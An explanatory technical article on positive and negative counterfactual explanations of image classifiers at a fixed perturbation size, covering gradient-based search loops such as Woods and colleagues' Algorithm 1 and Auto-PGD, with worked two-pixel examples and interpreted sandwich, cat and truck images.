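# Positive and negative counterfactual explanations of image classifiers at a fixed perturbation size

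## What does it mean to explain an image classifier by changing the image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "sandwich", "tabby cat" or "tow truck". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values learned from labelled examples. Nobody can tell by reading those values why the network classified a particular photograph as a tow truck. One way to find out is to alter the photograph and see how the classifier's output changes.

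To make a counterfactual explanation, a computer changes a photograph step by step until the change reaches a size fixed in advance. The changes are meant to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class, called the target class, in a positive explanation, or to lower it in a negative one. A person then compares the altered picture with the original. The target class need not be the class the classifier predicted or the correct one. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) described both kinds of explanation and named them "adversarial explanations" in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*.

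### Pixels, scores and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers, commonly scaled so that 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. Call the whole list $x$. The network puts $x$ through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and ends with one raw number for each class. These raw outputs are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and means little alone; what counts is how far it stands above or below the others. The softmax function turns the logits $y_1, \dots, y_V$ of $V$ classes into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

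$$s_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{y_j}}$$

Because of the exponential, modest changes in the logits produce large changes in the scores. Woods and colleagues give an example for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. If one class has a logit of 10 and the other 999 have logits of 0, the first class has a score of 95.7%. If its logit falls to 3.8, its score falls to 4.3%. If a rival's logit also rises to 6.2, the first class's score falls to 2.9% and the rival's rises to 32.1%.

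The other tool is the input gradient, $\partial s_t / \partial x$, where $s_t$ is the score of the target class $t$. It lists how fast the score would rise if each of the 150,528 input values increased very slightly while the rest stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the score, and subtracting it lowers the score. These rates hold only very close to the image, so a larger change requires taking a short step, recomputing the gradient and stepping again.

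### The size of a change

The perturbation, written $\delta$, is the changed image minus the original. It has one entry for each number in the image, and a norm measures its size as a single number. Three norms matter here. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

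Take a grey image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), and two ways of changing it:

| Perturbation δ | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large under L2, but the concentrated change is smaller under L1 and the spread-out change is smaller under L-infinity. An L1 limit therefore allows a few strong edits, while an L-infinity limit allows faint edits everywhere. Woods and colleagues measure size as root-mean-squared error (RMSE), which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of input values. Whatever the image's dimensions, an RMSE of 0 means no change and 1 means a change from an all-black to an all-white image. Both rows of the table have an RMSE of 0.25.

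### What a heatmap returns, and what it leaves out

When the method appeared, the leading explanations of image classifiers were heatmaps, which colour in some regions of the original photograph to show their influence on the score.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a technique for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and record in a grid how strongly each filter responds at each place. The technique computes the gradient of the logit for the class in question with respect to every grid in the last convolutional layer, then averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per filter. It adds the grids together using those weights and sets negative totals to zero. For two well-known networks of the time, the result was a 14-by-14 map, which the software stretches over the photograph.

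LIME needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, grey out random selections of them, and record the classifier's score for each altered copy. They then fit a linear model to these scores, with one weight per patch, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The explanation shows the patches with the largest positive weights. In their example, Google's Inception network gave one picture scores of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, but the patches shown for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

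Both techniques mark the parts of the picture that affected a score. Neither can mark anything the picture lacks, and both are vague about what mattered in the marked region. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this vagueness in their own map, which locates the cat easily but is too coarse to show why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. To address this, they multiplied the map by a sharper, pixel-level gradient picture, which brings out stripes and pointed ears, but only those already in the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro"; no selection of patches could explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

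The difference between a heatmap and a changed image is greatest when the question is why the classifier did *not* give some answer. One photograph in the 2019 paper shows a cat that the network failed to label "tabby cat". Woods and colleagues conclude from the photograph's positive explanation that the stripes and whiskers had too little contrast. A heatmap could have highlighted the cat's flank, but it could not have shown the bolder stripes that would have produced the right label.

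### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows how the image would have had to differ to change the classifier's output. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts counterfactual methods, which simulate alternative inputs, in a separate category from methods that capture correlations and methods that intervene on the model.

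Counterfactual explanation reached machine learning in its present form from a discussion of European data-protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a person refused by an automated system could use without understanding how the system works internally. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. More generally, a counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some variables, along with other values that would have changed the output if everything else had stayed the same. Many such explanations can be true at once. The ideal one changes the values as little as possible, and so describes what they call, borrowing a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

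Finding it is an optimisation problem. With the classifier $f$ held fixed, one looks for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ a distance, such as a weighted L1 norm or a squared L2 norm. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises straying from the original. In practice one solves for $x'$, increases $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

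A changed input can be close to the original and still make no sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned inputs with race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. These inputs were close to the originals and met the target, but they couldn't describe a real student. Forcing the variable to be 0 or 1 fixed this. Photographs have no comparably simple fix, because no short rule separates the lists of 150,528 numbers that look like photographs from the far more numerous lists that don't.

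### The same recipe on an ordinary image network

The outcome for images was known before the legal proposal. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had posed almost the same problem, which was to find the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network output a chosen label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. For every image and every network they studied, they found a solution so close to the original that people could hardly tell the two apart. One figure shows correctly classified photographs, each beside a near-identical copy that AlexNet labels "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in a standard digital image. Even magnified tenfold, the difference between the two images looks nothing like an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such altered images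 adversarial examples.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the accepted starting point for explaining why such small changes to an image can have such large effects. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the $n$ input values, and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. If every value with a positive weight rises by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and every value with a negative weight falls by $\epsilon$, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore increases with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Real networks are not plain weighted sums, but over short distances they behave enough like them for the argument to apply. In an ordinary ImageNet network that Woods and colleagues attacked, typical perturbations changed the input values by about 0.0033 on average, which is less than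 one brightness step, and moved the logits of the true and false classes by a combined 26. In the softmax example above, a fall of 6.2 was enough to take a class from near certainty to almost zero probability.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes this weakness as typical of these networks.

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". It meets the definition, since AlexNet would have answered "ostrich" if a certain faint speckle had been added to the photographs. But a person cannot see or describe the speckle, so the statement explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues suggested informally that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they are close to the original but do not represent a possible world. They held that counterfactuals could not serve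 reliably as explanations of images until someone found a way to characterise that space.

### From noise to visible features

Researchers made progress by changing the classifier, without defining the space of real images. A robust classifier is trained so that small changes to an image do not change its decision. The usual method is adversarial training, which uses training images altered within a set radius to make the classifier's error as large as possible. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared robust networks with ordinary ones. Starting from a test image, they followed the gradient towards the highest error within a radius much larger than the one used in training. The resulting images looked like the originals with added noise for ordinary networks, but for robust networks they showed features of another class, often clearly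 enough to pass for members of that class.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed images to raise the classifier's score for a class they chose. This operation alone turned horses into zebras and rough sketches of animals into realistic pictures. Their main purpose was to make images, and what the images might reveal about the classifier was secondary.

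Woods and colleagues credit Tsipras's group with first observing this effect, and made it their main subject. They propose training the network to be as robust as possible, so that imperceptible speckle no longer changes its scores much. They then follow the gradient of the target class's score, up or down, until the perturbation reaches a size limit $\rho$, and compare the resulting picture with the original. The more obvious place to stop is the decision boundary, where the top class switches, but they chose a fixed size because the boundary was often too close to the original for any feature to have become visible.

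Wachter's method, as in the loan applicant's case, fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that produces it. This approach instead fixes the size of the change and looks for the largest effect on the score. The decision may or may not change, and a positive explanation for the class already predicted only makes the classifier more confident. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, describe the positive form as the best use of a "perturbation budget", meaning the valid image within a given distance of the original that has the highest score for the target class. In their experiments, the search reached high confidence on an ordinary network without adding anything recognisable from the class, whereas on robust networks high confidence came only with visible changes that fit the class.

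One photograph in the 2019 paper shows a sandwich in a bun. The positive explanation for "sandwich", at an RMSE of 0.075, is the same photograph changed to expose the filling, with something like peppers or tomatoes and the beginnings of lettuce added. In the negative explanation, at the same size limit, the bun has lost its surface texture and the whole shape has become rounder.

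## How is an explanation of a chosen size computed?

A loop that alternates between two steps produces an explanation of a chosen size. While the perturbation is smaller than the size limit ρ, the loop moves the image a short way in the direction that changes the target class's score fastest. Once the perturbation exceeds ρ, the loop shrinks it slightly, then returns to changing the score. Woods and colleagues adapted this scheme from an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples, and changed little besides the rule for switching between the two steps.

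A classifier with only two pixels shows what the loop ought to find, because a few lines of arithmetic give the exact answer.

### An example with two pixels

An example image has two brightness values, $x = (0.5, 0.25)$. The classifier multiplies them by the weights $w = (3, 4)$ and adds a bias of −3, so the target class has a logit of 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 − 3 = −0.5. The one rival class always has a logit of 0. With two classes, the softmax function reduces to the logistic function, so the target class's score is $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.378. The rival class has the remaining 0.622, so the classifier predicts the rival class.

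A perturbation δ changes the logit by $w \cdot \delta = 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most $\lVert w \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$, with equality only when δ points the same way as $w$. Since $\lVert w \rVert = 5$, the perturbation of L2 norm $r$ that raises the logit the most is $r \times (0.6, 0.8)$, which raises it by $5r$. The opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount.

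Set the size limit at an RMSE of 0.1. With two input values that is an L2 norm of 0.1 × √2, or 0.141.

| | Perturbation δ | Changed image | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Decision boundary | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.56, 0.33) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Positive explanation | (0.085, 0.113) | (0.585, 0.363) | 0.207 | 0.552 |
| Negative explanation | (−0.085, −0.113) | (0.415, 0.137) | −1.207 | 0.230 |

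The decision flips at an L2 norm of 0.1, so the positive explanation crosses the decision boundary and the negative one moves away from it. The two perturbations are exact opposites because this classifier's gradient has the same direction at every image. The positive perturbation raises the score by about 0.17, while the negative one lowers it by about 0.15, because the logistic curve is steepest at 0.5 and flattens on either side. In a real network, the gradient's direction changes with the image, so the two perturbations are no longer exact opposites.

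### The loop, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the 2019 paper amounts to the following, where $x$ is the original image, $f$ the network and $t$ the class in question:

```
 1  δ ← 0,  smallest ← infinity
 2  repeat N times:
 3      s ← softmax( f( clip(x + δ) ) )
 4      if the stopping test is true:
 5          Δ ← 2δ
 6          if ‖δ‖ < smallest:  smallest ← ‖δ‖,  kept ← δ
 7      otherwise:
 8          Δ ← gradient of s_t with respect to x + δ
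 9          Δ ← η · Δ / ‖Δ‖
10      δ ← δ − rate · Δ   (with momentum)
11  return kept
```

The search starts from the unaltered image. In line 3 it adds the current perturbation, clips the values to between 0 and 1, and runs the network on the result. The stopping test in line 4 only pauses the push on the score, and the loop always runs $N$ times.

If the test is false, line 8 computes the gradient and line 9 rescales it to a fixed length η. The size of the network's gradient may vary greatly between images, and rescaling keeps only the direction. If the test is true, line 5 instead uses $2\delta$, the gradient of the squared L2 norm. Subtracting a small multiple of it shrinks every entry of the perturbation by the same proportion. Line 6 stores the perturbation if it is the smallest so far to pass the test.

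For an ordinary attack on a photograph whose true class is $t$, the test is

$$g_{\text{adv}}(s,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t - \max_{j \neq t} s_j < 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which becomes true when some other class overtakes the true one. For an explanation it is

$$g_{\text{explain}+}(\delta; \rho) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert \delta \rVert > \rho, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

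With the attack test, the search moves back and forth across the decision boundary to find the nearest crossing. The explanation test instead makes it move back and forth across a sphere of radius ρ around the original image, regardless of the classifier's decision. When ρ is an RMSE, this test also uses the RMSE as its norm.

For their attacks, Woods and colleagues ran 450 updates with a learning rate of 0.01, a momentum of 0.9 and η = 0.55. Suppose we apply these settings to the two pixels to raise the target score, leaving out momentum at first. Each push is then 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 long. The perturbation passes the limit of 0.1414 at the 26th update, when its norm is 0.143. Each shrinking move reduces the norm by 2%, so the first brings it down to 0.140, and the search pushes again. From then on, the norm stays between about 0.139 and 0.147. The stored perturbation gets closer to the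 limit, and after 44 updates its norm is 0.1415.

Momentum adds 90% of the previous update to the next one. With momentum, the norm of the perturbation passes the limit at the eighth update and rises to 0.22 before it starts to fall. The last perturbation in such a run may have a norm some distance above or below ρ, so the loop needs the record in line 6.

The settings also limit how far the search can travel. Momentum multiplies the step length by at most ten, to 0.055, so 450 updates can cover an L2 distance of about 24. This is enough for a 32 by 32 colour image, which reaches an RMSE of 0.1 at an L2 norm of 5.5. A 224 by 224 colour image reaches an RMSE of 0.075 at an L2 norm of 29, so the search needs longer steps or more of them.

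The loop clips the image but measures δ before clipping, so part of the measured size can lie outside the valid range, where it has no visible effect. If the program differentiates through the clipping, a pixel that has reached full brightness is not increased further, and the discrepancy between the measured and visible sizes stays small. Otherwise, the discrepancy can grow. If the first of the two pixels had started at 0.95, the perturbation (0.085, 0.113) would take it to 1.035, which clipping cuts to 1. The visible change would be (0.05, 0.113), with an L2 norm of 0.124 instead of 0.141, and the logit would rise by 0.60. Increasing the change to the second pixel to bring the norm back to 0.141 would give (0.05, 0.132) and a rise of 0.68.

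### Climbing or descending

A positive explanation raises the target class's score $s_t$, and a negative explanation lowers it. Line 10 of the pseudocode subtracts because optimisers minimise by convention, so the code as printed lowers $s_t$. This suits an attack on the true class, and with the size test in place, the same code produces a negative explanation.

A positive explanation requires only one change, a minus sign in front of the gradient in line 8. Changing the subtraction in line 10 to an addition would also raise the score, but the step that shrinks the perturbation would then enlarge it, so the perturbation would keep growing once it passed ρ.

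Woods and colleagues write that altering Algorithm 1 to maximise the class's loss instead of minimising it gives the negative form. This wording implies that Algorithm 1 computes the positive form, but the printed code computes the negative one, which can mislead a programmer.

The loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log s_t$, which falls as the score rises. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, increase the loss to make the classifier less confident and decrease it to make the classifier more confident. The gradient of $-\log s_t$ is the gradient of $s_t$ divided by $-s_t$, so after rescaling to a fixed length the two gradients differ only in sign. A program therefore takes the same step whether it decreases the loss or increases the score.

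Working with the logit instead does make a difference. Written out in terms of the logits $y_j$, the gradient of the score is

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x} = s_t \left( \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{j} s_j \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

Following the gradient raises the target class's logit and lowers the logits of its rivals, each in proportion to its current score. The changed image may therefore lose features of a strong rival as well as gain features of the target class.

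Rescaling cannot help when the computed gradient is exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that this happens when a score is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. They found a published classifier for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason, so a standard attack failed and the network looked robust. Dividing all its logits by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, restored the gradient and revealed that the network was vulnerable. A program that explains a class the network is almost certain of can have the same problem, whether it is raising or lowering that class's score.

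### Which image the loop keeps

An attack should store the smallest perturbation that passes the test, since a smaller perturbation that still changes the decision is a better answer. In an explanation, the same line stores the perturbation whose size is closest to ρ from above. The loop never compares the scores of the images it visits. If it first visits a perturbation with an RMSE of 0.0751 that raises the target class's score to 0.60, and later one with an RMSE of 0.0753 that raises it to 0.80, it returns the first, although the second has a much larger effect at nearly the same size.

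In the two-pixel example this does no harm, because every perturbation the loop visits points in the same direction. In a deep network the direction keeps changing as the search recomputes the gradient, so if the perturbation's size crosses ρ early, the search may not yet have found a good direction.

Woods and colleagues also released code, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *Example Code for "Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions"*. Its README describes the program as a cleaned-up reproduction of the main ideas, not the exact code behind the paper. One command takes a minute or two to explain the first ten test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, it writes a positive explanation for every class, with ρ set by the `--eps` option. The README doesn't state how to choose among the images visited during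 a search, so it can't be used to check the pseudocode on this point.

### Three problems that look alike

Discussions of counterfactual images often run together three optimisation problems, which give different answers for the same classifier and photograph.

One is to find the smallest change that flips the decision:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_j s_j(x+\delta) \neq c, \quad 0 \le x + \delta \le 1,$$

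where $c$ is the class the classifier must stop choosing. For the two pixels the answer is (0.06, 0.08), with an L2 norm of 0.1. Algorithm 1 approximates this problem when it runs with the attack test.

Another is the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds a distance to a weighted penalty for missing a desired output. If the desired score for the two pixels is 0.5 and the distance is the squared L2 norm, a weight λ of 1 gives a perturbation of norm 0.061 and a score of 0.451. Raising λ to 10 gives a norm of 0.094, and 100 gives 0.099. At any finite weight, the distance term prevents the score from reaching the desired value, so their procedure keeps raising λ. In the limit, it finds the closest input with exactly the desired output.

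The weight is hard to set. Boreiko and colleagues, who put it on the distance instead of the loss, object that it has no direct interpretation. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) raise a more practical problem in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They ran a well-known attack that minimises a weighted sum of this kind on many pictures of handwritten digits, and recorded the best weight it found for each. The weights ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, and were often higher for networks with adversarial training. In this attack, too small a weight leaves the decision unchanged, while too large a weight makes the perturbation bigger than necessary.

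The problem behind a positive explanation fixes the size and asks for the highest score. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, write it as

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \lVert x - z \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; s_t(z),$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and ε is the budget, here an L2 norm. They explicitly allow $t$ to be the class the classifier already predicts. For the two pixels and a budget of 0.141, the answer is the positive explanation in the table. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the negative explanation. Rony and colleagues state that version too, with the true class as $t$, as the search for the worst score within a given norm.

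Fixing the size makes the search easier. The fixed-size problem requires that δ be short enough and that it leave the pixels valid. Both conditions concern only δ, so simple arithmetic can restore them after any step. The smallest-flip problem has a condition on the network's prediction, and no simple formula moves an arbitrary image to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

### In what sense the change is minimal

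Woods and colleagues introduce the idea with an image that is minimally changed and still produces the desired output. This describes the smallest-flip problem rather than an explanation at a fixed ρ, whose size the user chose beforehand. Line 6 minimises the perturbation only to bring it back down to ρ after the search has overshot.

If the highest reachable score keeps rising as the budget grows, the true solution at budget ρ is still minimal in a weaker sense: it is the smallest change that reaches its own score. If a smaller change reached the same score, the extra budget would not have raised the highest reachable score. The two-pixel classifier meets this condition, so no perturbation shorter than 0.141 takes it to 0.552. For a real network, the loop in Algorithm 1 cannot guarantee even this weaker property, because it may miss the highest score available at ρ.

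### Stepping and projecting

Later work mostly replaces the shrinking phase with a projection. Projected gradient ascent takes a step up the objective and, if the step has left the permitted set, moves the image to the nearest point inside it. One update from the current image $x_k$ has two parts:

$$u = x_k + a_k \, \nabla F(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = P(u).$$

Here $F$ is the quantity to raise, such as the logarithm of the target class's score, $a_k$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection. For a limit on the L2 norm alone, projecting means multiplying an overlong perturbation by ρ/‖δ‖. With the two pixels, any first step longer than 0.141 overshoots in the right direction, and the projection puts the image exactly on the solution. Algorithm 1 spent 44 updates approaching the same point. (Some other norms have no convenient projection, and call for a different method known as Frank–Wolfe.)

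The step size matters more than this example suggests. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the objective typically levels off after a few iterations at a value short of the best, so running the search for longer achieves little. Their method, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the search. It begins with steps twice as long as the size limit, which let it explore the whole permitted region, and blends each new step with the previous one in proportions of 75% and 25%. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. After each halving it restarts from the best image found so far. In a run of 500 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 110, 205, 285, 350, 400, 435, 465 and 495, so the search covers a wide area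 at first and refines more often towards the end.

Auto-PGD returns the image with the highest objective of all those it visited. It can select by effect because every image it considers already satisfies the size limit. For someone who wants an explanation, the main difference from Algorithm 1 is that Algorithm 1 selects an image by its size, regardless of its effect.

The evidence that the adjustment helps comes from attacks, which perform the same computation as a negative explanation of the true class. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step searches (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of limited L-infinity norm. When all seven searches maximised the cross-entropy, Auto-PGD did more damage than the best of the other six on 32 of the 43 classifiers. With a larger allowance of steps, its objective rose more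 slowly at first but ended higher.

Augustin and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 500 steps to make their images, close to the 450 updates that Woods and colleagues used for attacks. Each step of either method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the two require about the same computation. So there is little reason to prefer the alternating loop when the size is fixed in advance, except to reproduce the 2019 results.

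### Steps of unit length

The fixed step length in line 9 came from Rony and colleagues, as the 2019 paper acknowledges. They introduced it because a trained network is often almost certain of the correct class. The cross-entropy for that class then starts close to zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during an attack, and so does the length of the gradient. A learning rate that suits the start of the search would therefore make the steps far too large by the end. Dividing the gradient by its length prevents this by making the step length independent of the gradient's size.

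Their attack handles the size of the perturbation differently from Algorithm 1. It keeps a current radius and, after every gradient step, rescales the perturbation to exactly that norm, lengthening it if necessary. It then multiplies the radius by 1 − γ if the classifier's decision has changed and by 1 + γ if it hasn't. Near the boundary the search alternates between the two updates, and each pair multiplies the radius by 1 − γ², which lets the search approach the boundary in small steps. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that changed the decision, so it solves the smallest-flip problem. It took under ten minutes for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while the weighted-sum attack took more than 35 hours.

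This attack would become a method for computing explanations if its radius were fixed at ρ. Every perturbation would then have the chosen size before clipping, and the program would only have to keep the one with the greatest effect.

### The result is a local optimum

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best image for a deep network. The score is not a concave function of the image. It has many peaks and ridges, and a search that follows the gradient climbs whichever one it is on. Augustin and colleagues note that the fixed-budget problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The result is at best a local optimum, an image that no small further change within the budget would improve. With a fixed step size, the search may only get close to one.

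The search may find only a local optimum, which limits what a viewer can conclude from a missing feature. If the positive explanation for "tabby cat" adds stripes but no whiskers, adding whiskers might still have raised the score as much or more, along a path the search did not take. Repeating the search from several random starting points is a partial check. Boreiko and colleagues used five starts of 75 steps each and accepted the result as an approximate solution. Wachter and colleagues also started from different random inputs and selected the best result, but they considered the other results useful too, because different local optima can provide different explanations of the same decision. Algorithm 1 runs once, always from the unaltered image, so it produces only one of these explanations.

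## What do positive and negative explanations each show?

A positive explanation shows what change to a picture would raise the classifier's score for class $t$, and a negative explanation shows what change would lower it. A picture that scores higher for "cat" may still look less like a cat to a person.

In a positive explanation, anything the search added was missing from the photograph or too faint, and anything it erased was apparently lowering the target class's score. In a negative explanation, anything it erased was apparently supporting the target class, and anything it added counts against that class. These interpretations are less reliable with more than two classes because of the softmax function.

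### Choosing the target class

The target of a positive explanation is usually the predicted class, the true class when the classifier is wrong, or a class unrelated to the image.

When the classifier is right, raising the predicted class's score shows what kept the classifier from being more confident. Woods and colleagues give the example of a vizsla, a hunting dog, which their ImageNet network identified correctly. They conclude from the positive explanation that the dog's colouring was not distinctive enough for a higher score. The colouring also suited "redbone", another breed, but the network would have needed a darker nose and eyes to predict it.

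When the classifier is wrong, it helps to raise the score for the true class and, separately, the score for the wrong class. Augustin and colleagues do this with a small photograph of a dog that every network in their comparison misclassified. In one row of pictures they raise the score for "dog", and in another they raise the score for the wrong class that the network chose. The L2 budget grows from 0.5 to 3, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is an RMSE of about 0.009 to 0.054. On the robust networks, both rows show features of the class whose score was raised. The "dog" row suggests what the photograph lacked, and the other row suggests what the network mistook for the wrong class. Both rows are positive explanations. A negative explanation would lower the wrong class's score, but Augustin and colleagues define only explanations that raise a score.

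Woods and colleagues made a similar pair for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog that their network labelled "frog". The positive explanation for "frog" exaggerated shading that resembled frog skin and was already present on the right side of the dog's face. The positive explanation for "dog" made almost the whole picture redder and increased its contrast. Neither class scored above 0.27 after the change. Woods and colleagues took this to mean that the photograph was unlike most of the training data and had just enough frog-like shading for the network to label it "frog".

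An unrelated target class works as a control. When Woods and colleagues raised the score for "horse" on their photograph of a sandwich, the search added legs to the sandwich. So the appearance of a class's features does not show that the classifier had nearly chosen that class. The scores are better evidence of how close it was, particularly when the viewer compares several target classes at the same size limit.

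A photograph may also belong to none of the classes. Augustin and colleagues changed such photographs to raise each network's confidence in the class it had predicted. A network with ordinary adversarial training often reached high confidence before strong features of the class were visible. A network also trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar photographs produced more reasonable scores.

### Five changes to one sandwich

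Woods and colleagues print both positive and negative explanations for only one everyday picture, the sandwich photograph. They limit the perturbation in each of the five changed versions to an RMSE of 0.075.

| Explanation | Visible change | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, "donut" | A hole appears, in line with a wrinkle in the bun | The wrinkle gave the search a place to start the hole |
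| Negative, "donut" | The sandwich loses its round shape | Roundness had supported "donut" |
| Positive, "sandwich" | The contents become visible | The additions are peppers or tomatoes, and the beginnings of lettuce |
| Negative, "sandwich" | The bun's texture becomes more uniform and its outline rounder | Texture had supported "sandwich" |
| Positive, "horse" | Legs appear, and a textured area at the upper left changes | The textured area has become a saddle |

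The middle column describes differences that anyone can check against the original. The right-hand column contains two kinds of inference. "Peppers" and "saddle" are a viewer's names for patches of colour. The statements about roundness and texture are claims about the network, and testing them requires evidence beyond the pictures.

In the two negative explanations, lowering the "donut" score removed the round shape, while lowering the "sandwich" score made the shape rounder. Sandwiches can have round buns, so it is not obvious why extra roundness should lower that score. The search may have made the picture less like a sandwich by making it more like a donut.

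### The cat without a face and the truck without a gap

In one CIFAR-10 example from Woods and colleagues, the network correctly labelled a photograph of a cat. In the positive explanation for "cat", the animal's body is blacker and has more contrast, but its face has almost disappeared.

They infer that the body supported "cat" and the face counted against it. They suggest that the network could not recognise a face in that position as a cat's, perhaps because the face was so small. The picture shows only that the search found a higher score through changes that erased the face. One way to test the inference would be to paint over the face in the original photograph and see whether the score for "cat" rises.

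For the same photograph, Woods and colleagues also raised the score for "truck", the network's second choice. The altered image shows a truck in the middle, with the corners mostly unchanged. They think the cat photograph was framed like many truck photographs in the training data, with its high-contrast upper right corner resembling the boundary between a trailer and the sky. At the same RMSE, the score reached 0.57 for "truck" but only 0.31 for "cat". They conclude that the photograph lies much closer to a large region of truck pictures than to a region of cat pictures, although the network classified the unaltered photograph as "cat".

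Another photograph shows a truck that the network classified as a car. The positive explanation for "truck" adds a gap between the cab and the trailer, and the score for "truck" rises steeply. Woods and colleagues name the missing gap as the main reason for the mistake. However, the whole perturbation caused the rise, and the gap is just the part that a viewer notices most easily. Isolating the gap's contribution would require adding the gap alone.

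The explanation for "car" in the same photograph makes the pillar beside the windscreen slope more gently and removes much of the colour around the wheel well. Woods and colleagues point out that neither feature is common in cars, so here the erased features make sense as evidence against "car". The change also makes it unclear whether the trailer is in the foreground.

They interpret an ImageNet photograph in nearly the same way. They write that the network failed to classify it as "trailer truck" because the cab and trailer were not clearly separate, and the network had learned during training to associate this lack of separation with "tow truck". Supporting the claim about training would require comparing the training photographs for the two classes.

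### Why lowering a score is not raising it in reverse

Since the scores add up to 1, the formula for the gradient of the target class's score can be rewritten as a sum over the rivals:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x} = s_t \sum_{j \neq t} s_j \left( \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

Each term pushes the target's logit and one rival's logit apart, with a weight that depends on the rival's current score. At the unaltered photograph, the direction that raises $s_t$ fastest is the exact opposite of the direction that lowers it fastest. The first step changes the scores and therefore the weights.

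When the search raises the target class, the strongest rival's score falls and so does its weight, which gives the other rivals more influence on later steps. A positive explanation therefore tends to suppress the leading rivals together. When the search lowers the target class, the rival that gains most also gains weight, so later steps raise it even more. As a result, a negative explanation tends to build up a single rival.

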